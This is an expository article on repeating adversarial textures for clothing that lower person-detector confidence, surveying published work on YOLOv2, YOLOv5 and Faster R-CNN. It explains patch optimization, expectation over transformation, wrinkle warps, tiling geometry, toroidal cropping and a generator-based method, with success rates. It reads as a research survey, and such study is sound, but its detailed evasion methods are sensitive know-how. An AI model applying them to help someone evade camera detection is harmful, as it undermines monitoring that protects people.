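# Repeating adversarial textures for clothing

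## Why a printed patch fails when the wearer turns

A repeating adversarial texture is a cloth pattern that makes software less likely to detect the wearer. It consists of a small printed unit repeated side by side across the fabric. Designers tune the unit by computer so that any part of the garment visible to a camera will lower the confidence of a person detector, a neural network that draws boxes around the people in an image. Research groups make such cloth mainly to learn how easily someone could evade an automated camera. The idea grew out of a simpler one, a single adversarial image printed in one place, which works well from the front but badly from almost any other angle.

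### From an image to scored boxes

Much of the early work on adversarial clothing attacked the detector YOLOv2. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how the network reduces an image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original and makes five predictions for each cell. Each prediction consists of a box (its centre, width and height), an objectness score for how likely the box is to contain an object, and a class score for each kind of object the network is trained to recognise. An image of 416 by 416 pixels gives 13 by 13 cells and 845 predictions, nearly all of them for empty background.

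The detector then discards most of these boxes. It removes any that score below a confidence threshold, which is set by whoever runs it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more people. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, used a threshold of 0.7, at which both of their detectors still found people in normal clothing more than 97% of the time. Another step, non-maximum suppression, deletes duplicate boxes around the same object. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, report that most detectors built on convolutional networks still need this step, while their own YOLO26 and the detectors built on transformers learn to give one box per object directly. YOLOv2 is an older design, and an attack on one detector may have little effect on another. Researchers call any effect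 that does carry over "transfer".

Evaluators check whether a surviving box correctly locates a person by comparing it with a true box, usually drawn by hand. They measure the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that exactly fits the upper half of a standing person has an IoU of 0.5. A detection usually counts only if its IoU is above 0.5, so this box would be a miss.

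The attacker only has to make every box that fits the person well score below the threshold. The person doesn't have to look like something else, such as a tree or a car.

### Gradient descent on a piece of cardboard

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until its boxes match the people in the training images. An attacker with a copy of the network can keep the weights fixed and adjust the picture instead. Thys and colleagues did this for a square of cardboard about 40 cm on a side. They started with a patch of random pixels and used YOLOv2 to locate people in photographs of pedestrians. They pasted the patch over the middle of each person, ran the detector again, and aimed to lower the highest objectness score left in the image. Backpropagation works back through the network from that score to find how to change each pixel of the patch to lower it. They changed the pixels slightly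 in that direction and repeated the process with more photographs.

Their loss had two further terms. One holds the colours close to those a printer can reproduce. The other, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a pattern δ, a common form is

TV(δ) = Σ |δ(i, j) − δ(i+1, j)| + |δ(i, j) − δ(i, j+1)|

with the sum running over all pixels. Speckle makes this number large and broad areas of colour keep it small. The smoothness costs something on screen and pays for itself outdoors. When Xu and colleagues gave this term a light weight, their pattern succeeded in 82% of digital test frames and 51% of filmed ones. With three times the weight the figures were 74% and 57%. They think a real camera may not capture the sharper pattern well.

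A camera also changes its angle and the light changes through the day. Adversarial images tend to stop working after small changes of this kind, a problem that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, expectation over transformation (EoT), draws random transformations at every step of the descent and optimizes the average result. An attacker who applies EoT to a detector minimizes the expected score E(s(t(δ))), where t is a random change of scale, rotation, brightness or noise, instead of the score s(δ) of one pasted pattern. The best-known product of EoT is a 3D-printed turtle, which an image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. Athalye and colleagues also noticed that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object's surface.

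Thys and colleagues varied their patch in much this way, turning it by up to 20 degrees in each direction. When they pasted it digitally onto test photographs, the detector found 26.46% of the people it had found without the patch, at a threshold of 0.4. With a square of random noise, it found 87.14%, so a bright square alone explains little of the effect. With a version that minimized the product of objectness and class score, it found 39.31%. In one case, this version came to resemble a teddy bear, another class the detector can identify. When the best patch failed, it was usually away from the centre of the body. Position also seemed to matter a good deal in filmed trials with a printed copy.

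### How researchers score an attack

A figure such as 26.46% holds for only one threshold, whereas average precision (AP) avoids choosing one. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), which concerns aircraft landing, describes the standard method. The evaluator matches predicted boxes to true ones by IoU, ranks them from most to least confident, and goes down the list. At each point, recall is the share of real objects found so far, and precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Since the attacker wants the detector to do badly, lower AP means a stronger attack.

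In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) use the detector's own output on the unaltered photographs as the "true" boxes for their digital tests. The AP without any attack is therefore exactly 1.000, and people whom the detector would have missed anyway are not counted.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the more common measure for filmed tests. Hu and colleagues define it as the share of images in which no box above the confidence threshold overlaps the true box with an IoU over 0.5. Suppose five frames show a person in a patterned shirt, and the most confident box that meets the overlap requirement in each frame scores 0.92, 0.64, 0.38, 0.27 and 0.08. At a threshold of 0.2, the detector misses the person only in the last frame, so the ASR is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 makes it miss the person in the last three frames,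 which raises the ASR to 60% for the same shirt.

The mean attack success rate (mASR) averages the ASR over several thresholds. Hu and colleagues use 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. For the five frames, the mASR is about 0.56. An mASR close to 1 is hard to achieve, because the detector must miss the person even when it keeps boxes with very low confidence.

ASRs from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, which favours the attack, but they also required the detector to find a second person in ordinary clothes in the same frame. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a single threshold of 0.5.

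### From cardboard to a T-shirt

Unlike cardboard, a shirt does not stay flat. Xu and colleagues re-optimized the patch by Thys and colleagues on their own training footage, at the size of their own pattern, then printed it on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. The patch fooled YOLOv2 in 18% of frames.

Their remedy was to put the wrinkles into the optimization. They filmed people in a T-shirt with a checkerboard print, located the corners of the squares in each frame, and worked out how the corners had moved from one frame to another. A thin plate spline (TPS), a smooth two-dimensional warp, then fills in the movement of every point between the corners. For a point p with coordinates x and y, the shift in each direction is

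a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

where rᵢ is the distance from p to the i-th corner. The first three terms move, stretch or shear the cloth as a flat sheet, and the sum bends it. These warps joined the random transformations of EoT, so that the pattern had to go on working while it creased.

The resulting shirt reached an ASR of 57% against YOLOv2, averaged over indoor, outdoor and unfamiliar scenes. The same method without the TPS warps reached 37%, so modeling wrinkles accounts for a large part of the gap. The patterns transferred poorly between detectors. In digital tests, a pattern made for either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN (an older detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them) fooled the other in only 10 to 13% of frames.

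The shirt worked well when the wearer stood within about 20 degrees of facing the camera, but its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees. Posture also mattered. Wearers who ran in place in front of the camera escaped detection in 63% of frames, and wearers who sat down in 32%. Xu and colleagues attributed the lower rate to the sitting body covering more of the print.

### The segment-missing problem

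When the wearer turns, the camera sees only a cropped and bent part of the patch, which weakens the attack. Hu and colleagues named this loss of strength the segment-missing problem, and they also use the term when the camera sees parts of several patches at once.

The torso can be modelled roughly as an upright cylinder, with the patch covering a quarter of its circumference. When the wearer turns 60 degrees, a sixth of the patch is out of sight and the rest looks about half as wide as the full patch did from the front. At 90 degrees, half the patch is hidden and the other half is squeezed into a fifth of the original width. At 30 degrees, the whole patch is still visible in the model and only 13% narrower, yet this is where the T-shirt's success fell away. Xu and colleagues blame occlusion, so presumably an arm or a fold of cloth hid part of the print before the curve of the body did.

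These patches work poorly when part of them is missing because they were not optimized to work that way. EoT optimizes a pattern for the transformations it samples and does not guarantee that the pattern will work under others. Thys and colleagues rotated, scaled, brightened and dimmed their patch but did not crop it, so the optimization did not favor patterns that still work when half is missing. It could produce one large structure spread over the full square. Training with the TPS warps of Xu and colleagues helps a pattern work when the fabric creases, but does not prepare it for losing its left side.

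The problem extends beyond the two early designs. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, found that most methods work only when the body faces the camera. Zhang and colleagues add that the physical success rates for most patch attacks cover only the front view. Those rates may be accurate, but they are of little use for predicting how a patch will perform against a camera on a wall, since the wearer rarely chooses the angle.

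Repeating the patch across the clothing so that some copy always faces the camera helps only partly, because the camera may see the edges of four copies but no complete one. To address this, Hu and colleagues optimized the repeating unit on crops that cross its borders, so that any visible section of the cloth has some effect.

### What the tailor has to do

Another fix is to keep a large design and plan where each part will sit on the body. The choice between the two matters as much for sewing the garment as for optimizing the design.

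In an all-over repeat, the unit recurs in both directions, as on ordinary cloth sold by the metre. The tailor can lay the pattern pieces wherever they waste least fabric, and can cut a child's shirt or a long dress from the same length. Hu and colleagues printed a texture of this kind on polyester and had a professional tailor make T-shirts, skirts and dresses from it. Seams interrupt the repeat, but they should do limited harm if every fragment of the cloth is adversarial by itself.

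A placement print has a fixed position on particular garment pieces, like a picture centred on the chest. The tailor must cut each piece exactly where its part of the design lies and sew it so that the design ends up in the position used during optimization. A new size or cut may need a new layout. Zhang and colleagues optimized a texture for set places on a shirt and trousers. In simulation, the detector regained some of its AP when they shifted the texture, especially if they had optimized it for exact placement. They regard such shifts as inevitable because bodies differ in shape, so they varied the texture's position during optimization by up to a tenth of its width and height.

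A repeating pattern lets the tailor cut the cloth anywhere and may keep working when the wearer turns, but there is reason to expect that repetition weakens the attack. A unit that must work through every possible crop has more conditions to meet than a patch that the camera always sees whole, and work on EoT showed that patterns tend to need to be stronger when they must work under a wider range of conditions. How much attack strength does repetition lose, and how much does it recover when the viewpoint changes, when something covers part of the garment, or when the cloth is cut at an arbitrary place?

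The other open question is how far such cloth can pass as an ordinary print. Its repetition wouldn't look unusual, since checks and florals repeat too, but the colours and shapes within each repeating unit might. Wei and colleagues found that attacks on vision systems usually trade effectiveness, robustness and inconspicuousness against one another.

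## Repeating an existing patch across the cloth

The simplest way to cover a garment is to print a patch that already works repeatedly, edge to edge, without optimizing it again. This produces a tiled patch. Two papers tested tiled patches, and their results seem to conflict. When Hu and colleagues tiled an effective patch and cut random pieces from the result, it lost most of its effect. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) found that a patch with no measurable effect hid the wearer in 62% of images once it was tiled. Both tests included the patch by Thys and colleagues.

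### Random crops from a tiled sheet

Hu and colleagues copied the patches published by Thys and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues and tiled each one into a sheet. They pasted random crops of each sheet onto people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs and ran YOLOv2 on the images. The intact Thys patch lowered average precision (AP) from 1.000 to 0.352, but random crops of the tiled version lowered it only to 0.827. For the Xu patch, AP was 0.744 intact and 0.844 tiled. Hu and colleagues attributed the intact Xu patch's weak effect to its having been optimized on different images.

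A repeating pattern of random colours gave an AP of 0.963, so the tiled crops still lowered AP more than an arbitrary bright print did. Relative to that baseline, the Thys patch kept about 22% of its effect when tiled, and the Xu patch kept about 54%.

Another experiment moved the crop gradually from exactly on the original patch, at a shifting ratio of 0, to completely off it, at a ratio of 1. The single patch grew weaker as the ratio increased. Tiling reduced the loss but did not remove it. On a tiled sheet, moving one full unit along a row lands on the next copy, so the attack should be weakest about halfway, where the crop straddles two copies. A texture that Hu and colleagues had optimized for repetition kept its strength at every ratio.

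### What a window on the cloth contains

Some simple geometry shows how badly a random crop breaks up the patch. Let the unit be a square of side 1, and let a window of the same size land on the tiled sheet at a random offset (u, v), with u and v each between 0 and 1. The joins between copies divide the window into four rectangles, with areas

(1 − u)(1 − v), u(1 − v), (1 − u)v and uv.

If a window the size of one patch is offset from the repeating grid by fractions u and v of the patch's width and height, the largest intact piece in it covers max(u, 1 − u) × max(v, 1 − v) of the window. Each factor averages 3/4 over random offsets, so the piece covers 9/16 of the window on average, or about 56%. This falls to 1/4 in the worst case, when u = v = 1/2. About 14% of random windows contain at least three-quarters of one copy in a single piece.

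Because the sheet repeats, a window exactly the size of one unit still contains every part of the patch once, but in the wrong arrangement. In the worst case, the patch's four corners meet in the middle of the window and its centre is split among the window's corners. If Hu and colleagues cut their random crops at the size of the original patch, as they did in the shifting experiment, then rearrangement alone reduced the Thys patch's effect by more than three-quarters. That suggests the patch works mainly through large structures, since small motifs would mostly stay intact.

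*DePatch* (2024) calls this weakness self-coupling, meaning that the parts of a patch depend on one another, so damage to one can disable the rest. It tests patches with random wrap-around crops and with random areas masked out, and attributes the Thys patch's losses to self-coupling.

The chance that the window holds a complete copy rises quickly as the window grows. If it is w units wide and h units high, with both between 1 and 2, the chance is (w − 1)(h − 1). This is 25% at 1.5 by 1.5 units and 100% at 2 by 2. Even then, the complete copy may fill only a quarter of the window, with fragments of other copies around it. We can't tell from geometry whether those fragments help, do nothing or interfere.

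### Tiled shirts on people who turn

A real shirt shows more of the pattern than a patch-sized crop does, and it can also be seen from behind. Hu and colleagues printed the single and tiled versions of both patches on clothing and filmed three people turning slowly in a circle, 2 metres from the camera. They filmed each person in each garment once indoors and once outdoors, and took 32 frames from each video, which gave 192 test images per garment.

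Over all these frames, each patch worked better tiled than single. The single patches worked when the wearer faced the camera but became less effective as the wearer turned. The tiled patches had some effect from many directions, but their mASR stayed below 0.5 at almost every angle. A random texture had an mASR of about 0.09 over the full turn.

Modelling the torso as a cylinder helps explain the gain. If the patch again covers a quarter of the circumference, four copies fit around the body. The camera sees half the circumference, or two patch widths, so at least one copy is always visible across its full width. A copy whose centre is turned by an angle φ from the camera appears cos φ times as wide as it would from straight in front. The copy most nearly facing the camera is never turned more than 45 degrees, so it keeps at least 71% of its frontal width, whereas a single patch shrinks far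 more when the wearer turns side-on.

Whether a view of the shirt contains a complete copy of the patch depends heavily on the size of the repeat. If the chest is 1 metre round and the shirt is 60 cm long, ignoring arms and folds, every view contains a complete copy with a 25 cm repeat. With a 40 cm repeat, about the size of the original cardboard patch, the visible cloth is 1.25 repeats wide and 1.5 repeats high, and only one view in eight contains a complete copy.

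### Tiled patches on rendered clothes

Wang and colleagues compared the patterns in simulation. They put each pattern on the shirt and trousers of a three-dimensional human model, rendered the model from different viewpoints and at different scales, and placed it in street scenes with varied weather and light. The test set had 1,216 images, and the detector was YOLOv5, a later model in the same family as YOLOv2, which Hu and colleagues attacked.

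The tests covered five adversarial patterns, each in an ordinary version and in a tiled version that repeats across all the clothing. AdvPatch is the Thys patch. NatPatch comes from a generative network that keeps it close to a natural image, such as a dog's head. T-SEA and AdvReal are later patches with more elaborate training. AdvTexture is the texture that Hu and colleagues optimized for repetition.

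| Pattern | ASR, ordinary version | ASR, tiled | False boxes per 100 images, ordinary version | False boxes per 100 images, tiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 12.6% | 62.1% | 2 | 2 |
| NatPatch | 37.7% | 66.7% | 8 | 2 |
| AdvTexture | 39.1% | 96.9% | 2 | 2 |
| T-SEA | 41.2% | 94.6% | 14 | 12 |
| AdvReal | 72.5% | 97.2% | 86 | 31 |

The false-box columns are estimates based on the published precision and recall, assuming one person per image. A false box is any "person" box that does not match the true one.

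A randomly generated camouflage covering the same clothes had an ASR of 12.8%, so the untiled Thys patch did no better than an unoptimized print. Tiling the patch raised its ASR by almost 50 percentage points, and tiling raised the ASR of every other pattern too.

Repeating NatPatch across the cloth brings a gain of 29 points but probably makes the clothing look less natural. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) remark in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* that a dog's head on the front of a T-shirt looks natural, while dog heads all over it would look weird.

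### Printed area

Accounting for printed area resolves much of the conflict. In their crop test, Hu and colleagues pasted a piece of the tiled sheet where the single patch would have gone. Tiling broke up the pattern without adding printed area, and the attack became less effective. On their real shirts and on the rendered clothes of Wang and colleagues, tiling added a lot of printed area and made the attack more effective. The two papers therefore agree on the direction of tiling's effect on clothes.

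Clothing has a much larger area than a typical patch. According to Zhang and colleagues, attackers usually paste a square patch with an edge 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box. For a box 1.75 metres high and 0.6 metres wide, the patch is 37 cm on each side and covers about 13% of the box. A shirt and trousers might show half a square metre of cloth from the front, nearly four times the area of the patch, and they also cover the sides and back.

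Zhang and colleagues found that a patch's size matters even when it isn't repeated. They made the edges of a single patch up to 50% longer while keeping the number of pixels the same. At the largest size, a patch optimized against a defended detector lowered that detector's AP about as far as the undefended detector's.

Covering more area does little if the pattern is not adversarial, as the random camouflage results show. The AdvTexture row gives some idea of how much extra area helps when joins do no harm. Hu and colleagues had optimized that texture to survive cropping, and its ASR still rose from 39.1% to 96.9% when it covered all the clothing. The ordinary version's ASR must have been low largely because it covered so little of the body.

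*AdvReal* (2025) describes a layout between the single-patch and tiled designs, with 14 separate, complete copies of a patch, six on a long-sleeved top and eight on the trousers. It keeps the printed area equal across methods. On YOLOv5, the Thys patch reached an ASR of 51.5% in this layout, while plain white, grey and noise patches stayed at about 5% or below. The Thys result is much closer to the tiled result of Wang and colleagues than to their single-patch result, which suggests that most of the gain comes from having many copies in view.

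The comparison between the two laboratories is unreliable, however. Fourteen copies of NatPatch reached 16.2% in *AdvReal*, whereas Wang and colleagues got 37.7% without tiling the patch.

### Stronger patches

The old Thys patch gained so much from tiling on the rendered clothes that better source patches cannot explain why the two papers seem to disagree. Better source patches help explain why the other tiled patterns ranged from 67% to 97%.

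*T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a good example because part of its training resembles the damage that tiling does. In 90% of training steps, it masked a random square with an edge 0.4 times that of the patch. This covers up to 16% of the patch and discourages reliance on any one area. On YOLOv5, adding the masking to the basic method lowered the detector's mean average precision under attack from 13.4% to 6.8%. With the paper's other changes, it fell to 1.4%.

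*AdvReal* also describes training with random occlusion. When a grey square hid the central ninth of the AdvReal patch, its ASR on YOLOv2 was 84.2%, a few points below its unobstructed score. The next-best patch, T-SEA, reached 36.2% in the same test.

Such training should make a patch less sensitive to joins, though neither paper tests the patch in a rearranged form. Tiled T-SEA and tiled AdvReal roughly matched tiled AdvTexture, even though only AdvTexture had been optimized to repeat. This casts some doubt on the idea that a pattern needs special optimization to work when repeated. But all three scores are so close to 100% that there could be a real difference between the patterns that the test can't detect.

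A patch's effect also depends on whether it was made for the detector under attack. Hu and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, the same detector Thys and colleagues had designed their patch to fool. Huang and colleagues applied the Thys method to several detectors and found that YOLOv5's mean average precision was 13.4% against a patch made for YOLOv5 and 43.4% against one made for YOLOv2. If Wang and colleagues used a patch made for YOLOv2, poor transfer between detectors would explain part of the patch's weak initial performance.

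### When a bad box counts as a miss

Some of the very high scores also depend on what counts as hiding someone. With an IoU requirement of 0.5, an attack succeeds even when the detector draws a "person" box around just the wearer's chest, which a guard watching the screen might well notice. The false boxes in the table show that this could affect the scores. The ordinary AdvReal patch left roughly 86 of them per 100 images. Tiling cut that to about 31, still far more than the other patterns produced. Wang and colleagues attribute the low precision of tiled AdvReal to extra false detections.

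Hu, Chu and colleagues tested tiled patches on rendered clothes and averaged the results over 37 viewing angles. They also lowered the IoU threshold so that looser boxes counted as detections. Against Faster R-CNN, the tiled Thys patch had an attack success rate of 86.0% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 72.3% at 0.1. NatPatch's success rate fell from 67.4% to 43.7%, while random camouflage stayed near 1% at both thresholds.

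These results support Wang and colleagues' claim that tiled patches can be strong on a whole outfit, even by a stricter standard. The stricter standard also reversed the order of the patterns. AdvTexture fell from almost 100% to 21.7%, well below the tiled Thys patch, so a pattern optimized for repetition does not always beat an existing patch that is simply tiled.

### What the papers leave out

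An mASR below 0.5 is not directly comparable with an ASR of 62%, because mASR averages over nine confidence thresholds. Hu and colleagues also used printed T-shirts, whereas Wang and colleagues covered a rendered shirt and trousers. Less cloth, real wrinkles and imperfect printing could all have weakened the tiled patches on the real shirts.

Repeat size could matter as much as any of these, but Hu and colleagues do not state the width of a unit on their tiled shirts in centimetres, and the main text of *AdvTiles* does not say how many copies fit across its rendered clothes. It also omits where the single patches sat, how large they were and which detector they were made for. Its tests by distance and viewing angle include no tiled patches, so the 62% for the Thys patch could be an average of very good results from some views and very poor results from others.

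Smaller units would not necessarily be better, because more complete copies would fit into each view but each copy would cover fewer pixels. If a person's box is 300 pixels high and 100 wide, a patch of the usual size is about 63 pixels across. At half that size, it is about as wide as one cell of YOLOv2's grid, and fine detail starts to disappear. Each patch and distance should have a best repeat size, small enough to fit on the body but large enough for the camera to capture. Finding it would require printing the same patch at several repeat sizes and filming each garment through a full turn.

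## How a repeating texture is optimized

Tiling disrupts an ordinary patch because its optimization never included the joins between copies. Hu and colleagues include these joins in their method, Toroidal-Cropping-based Expandable Generative Attack (TC-EGA). It combines crops that wrap round the edges of the repeating unit with a neural network that can produce texture of any size. They first train the network to produce texture that is adversarial everywhere, then use it to search for one small unit that works well when repeated.

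### Crops that wrap round the edges

The cropping is easiest to follow in pixels, and Hu and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that works on pixels alone. Take a square unit u that is L pixels on a side. To cut a crop of w by w pixels starting at row i and column j, fill row a and column b of the crop with

c(a, b) = u((i + a) mod L, (j + b) mod L)

where a and b run from 0 to w − 1, and "mod L" means the remainder after dividing by L. A crop that runs off the right edge of the unit continues at the left edge, and a crop that runs off the bottom continues at the top. The result is exactly what a window on the tiled cloth would show, but the computer only has to store one unit. The name comes from topology. Rolling up a sheet until its left and right edges meet gives a tube, and bending the tube until its ends meet gives a ring, or torus, which has no edges to run off.

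The pixel version uses a unit of 300 by 300 pixels and crops of 150 by 150. Suppose a crop starts at row 250 and column 250. Only 50 rows and 50 columns are left before the edge, so the other 100 of each come from the beginning of the unit. The crop joins four pieces:

| Position in the crop | Rows × columns | Source in the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 50 × 50 | Bottom right corner |
| Top right | 50 × 100 | Bottom left corner |
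| Bottom left | 100 × 50 | Top right corner |
| Bottom right | 100 × 100 | Top left corner |

This is the point on the cloth where four copies meet. At each step, the optimizer picks a random offset (i, j) and adjusts the crop's pixels as it would for an ordinary patch. Over many steps this minimizes the average

(1/L²) Σ U(cᵢⱼ)

where the sum runs over all L² offsets and U is a loss that is low when the crop hides people well. About three-quarters of the 90,000 possible crops cross at least one join, so a pattern that fails at the joins gets a poor average.

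With wrapping, every pixel also appears in exactly a quarter of the crops, so all pixels are optimized equally often. Hu and colleagues compared this with ordinary random crops, which stay inside a large patch. With a 300-pixel patch, the middle pixels would appear in almost every ordinary crop, but each corner pixel would appear in only one of the 22,801 possible crops. The optimizer would rarely adjust the edges, and nothing would make opposite edges fit together.

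When both cover the same area of the body, a repeating texture can at best equal the ideal single patch. Every crop of the texture is itself a patch of w by w pixels, so neither the loss of any crop nor the average loss over all crops can be lower than that of the best possible patch of that size. Optimizers rarely find the ideal patch, though, so a good texture can still beat a particular patch in a test.

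Two papers deal with the joins in other ways. *Area is all you need* (2023) tiles a square patch until it is as large as the whole training photograph, so that people in different places get different parts of the pattern. It does this because the clothing vendor could not guarantee the position or orientation of the print on a garment. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that sharp seams partly undermine the attack and create an edge that some defences can detect. Ordinary quilting, which hides a seam by cutting along a path where neighbouring copies match well, neutralized the attack, so *AdvSerial* also considers the detector's internal features in a narrow band around the seam. Toroidal cropping makes this repair less necessary because the unit is optimized with its joins visible from the start.

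### What the loss measures

Hu and colleagues call the loss an energy function, a term from physics for a quantity that is low in favoured states. For a crop c it is

U(c) = (1/β) × (U_obj(c) + α U_TV(c))

U_obj is the detector's confidence in its "person" boxes, averaged over boxes, photographs and random transformations. U_TV is the total variation of the crop, a penalty on speckle that Thys and colleagues also used. The coefficient α weights this penalty, and β scales the whole loss.

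Hu and colleagues first ran the detector on 614 unaltered photographs of pedestrians to find where to paste the crops. They kept boxes with a confidence above 0.5 for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, and above 0.75 for Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. During optimization, they randomly changed each crop's scale, contrast and brightness, added noise, and bent it with thin plate spline warps before pasting it onto a person.

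Averaging the confidence scores over boxes differs from the approach of Thys and colleagues, who lowered only the highest score in the image. But the average can fall while one box keeps a high score, and that box is enough to detect someone.

The crop is pasted flat onto the photograph. Zhang and colleagues point out that the optimization is still based on patches, although the method has "texture" in its name. Hu and colleagues considered using a three-dimensional model of a clothed body but thought that rendering at the time could not imitate the natural movement of cloth well enough. Their optimization therefore represents a turning wearer mainly by changing which part of the pattern is visible, and it does not model how the pattern narrows towards the sides of the body. Their list of random transformations also omits rotation, so a sleeve cut sideways from the cloth may use the pattern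 in a way the optimization did not cover.

Total variation helps smooth the joins between repeats. It is computed on the crop, so it includes pairs of pixels on opposite sides of a join, and a hard edge there raises the loss. It is also the only term that directly concerns how the cloth looks. No term compares the pattern with real fabric, so the pattern can have strange colours and shapes as long as they are fairly smooth.

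### A generator for texture of any size

The full method adjusts the input to a generator, a network that turns random numbers into an image, rather than adjusting pixels directly. The design resembles the one in *Texture Synthesis with Spatial Generative Adversarial Networks* (Jetchev, Bergmann and Vollgraf, 2016). The 2016 generator started from a grid of random numbers, whereas many others at the time turned a single list of random numbers into an image of fixed size. It used only convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the grid and do the same calculation at every position, so a bigger grid gives a bigger image without any change to the network. After training on a satellite photograph of Barcelona, for example, it could produce imaginary street plans of any size.

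Hu and colleagues' generator has seven convolutional layers. Its input, the latent variable, is a 9 by 9 grid with 128 numbers in each cell, all drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Its output is a 324 by 324 pixel colour image. If the output grows in proportion to the grid, each cell accounts for 36 by 36 pixels. Hu and colleagues trained the generator to lower the energy function, whereas Jetchev and colleagues trained theirs to imitate example images.

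They prove that such a network gives every location the same distribution of patches. The argument goes backwards from the output:

1. A patch of w by h pixels depends only on a limited window of the layer before it. With filters of a by b, that window measures w + a − 1 by h + b − 1. Repeating this through all the layers leads to a limited window of the latent grid.
2. The filters are the same everywhere, so two patches in different places are the same function of their own windows.
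3. The latent numbers are independent and all follow one distribution, so the two windows also have the same distribution.
4. Applying the same function to inputs with the same distribution gives outputs with the same distribution.

Hu and colleagues therefore only need to train the generator on small outputs. If these are usually adversarial, patches from anywhere on a much larger sheet should usually be adversarial too. The theorem does not guarantee that every patch is equally strong, since patches from the same sheet can differ by chance.

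Strictly, the proof holds only for shifts by whole cells. The formula for the window in its first step describes a layer that keeps the grid spacing unchanged, but the generator turns 9 cells into 324 pixels, so it must enlarge the grid somewhere. Pixels at different positions within a cell can then depend on the latent numbers in slightly different ways.

The proof also doesn't cover the borders, where a filter runs off the edge of the grid and has no numbers to work on. Software often fills the gap with zeros. *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) showed that these zeros provide a generator with information about position in the image. A generator trained on a picture of balloons could put the sky and ground in sensible places with the zeros, but lost this information without them. The effect starts at the border and spreads inwards through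 successive layers. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared several ways of filling the gap and found that zeros provide more information about position than wrapping the image round does.

Hu and colleagues write that all their layers use "zero padding". If they mean a border of zeros, each small training patch contains border effects that are absent from the middle of a large cloth. In the Zalando network, a pixel can depend on latent cells up to about two cells away. If Hu's network has the same reach, only the central 5 by 5 cells of a 9 by 9 grid, or 31% of the area, would be free of these effects. The phrase could also mean no padding, in which case the borders would not undermine the proof. *A geometrically aware auto-encoder for multi-texture synthesis* (2023) describes a texture generator that leaves out padding to avoid artefacts at the border.

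### Keeping the outputs varied

A generator trained only to lower the energy could learn to produce nearly the same patch from every input, which would leave little to choose from in stage two. Hu and colleagues therefore aim for a whole distribution of patches, in which stronger ones are more likely:

p(c) = exp(−U(c)) / Z

A smaller coefficient β makes this distribution favour the best patches more strongly. If one patch scores 0.2 lower than another on U_obj + α U_TV, it is 1.2 times as likely as the other when β = 1 and 7.4 times as likely when β = 0.1.

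Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and calculating it would mean adding up exp(−U) over every possible patch. With 256 levels for each colour value, there are more than 10 to the power of 750,000 images of 324 by 324 pixels. Training the generator avoids the problem. Let q be the distribution of its outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from p, works out as

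KL(q ‖ p) = E[U(c)] − H(q) + log Z

where E is the average over the generator's outputs and H(q) is their entropy, a measure of how widely they vary. Since log Z does not depend on the generator, training can ignore it. Minimizing the other two terms means lowering the average energy while keeping the outputs varied.

Entropy is hard to calculate for images, so Hu and colleagues use the mutual information between the patch and its latent variable z, which is how much the patch reveals about the numbers that produced it. They estimate this with an auxiliary network T, which takes in a patch and a latent variable and gives the pair a score. Training teaches T to give high scores to pairs that belong together and low scores to mismatched pairs. The estimate is

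I = E[−sp(−T(c, z))] − E[sp(T(c, z′))], with sp(t) = log(1 + eᵗ)

where z is the latent variable that produced c, and z′ is a fresh random one. If the generator always makes the same patch, T has no way to tell the pairs apart, and the best possible value is −2 log 2, or about −1.39. If every patch clearly reveals its latent variable, the value can approach 0. Hu and colleagues train the two networks together to minimize E[U(c)] − I.

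Kumar, Ozair and colleagues had already derived the same objective for a different purpose in *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models* (2019). They tested it on images that combine four handwritten digits. Their generator produced all 10,000 possible combinations, while a standard alternative produced 9,538. This is good evidence that the objective can keep outputs varied, though digits are much simpler than adversarial patches.

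Hu and colleagues call their training objective "equivalent" to minimizing the KL divergence, which is too strong. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, note that researchers chose the objective's estimator because it works well in practice, and that it does not give a tight bound. The objective also replaces entropy with mutual information, and Geng and colleagues point out that the two differ by the entropy left in the patch once z is known. For a generator with continuous outputs and no added noise, that difference is minus infinity. Hu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this term is infinite, but drop it as a constant. Geng and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a little random noise to the generator's output.

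Because of these gaps, the generator may only roughly follow the intended distribution. This probably matters little here, since stage two only needs a variety of strong patterns to search through.

### Optimizing a unit of 16 cells

After stage one, the network can turn random latent numbers into adversarial cloth of any size, but the cloth does not repeat and some parts may be weaker than others. Networks of this kind also struggle to produce regular patterns. Jetchev and colleagues found that theirs could not learn a chessboard, because distant parts of the output are independent of each other. Bergmann, Jetchev and Vollgraf (2017) solved this in *Learning Texture Manifolds with the Periodic Spatial GAN* by adding waves to the latent grid. Hu and colleagues produce a repeating pattern more directly, by repeating the latent numbers.

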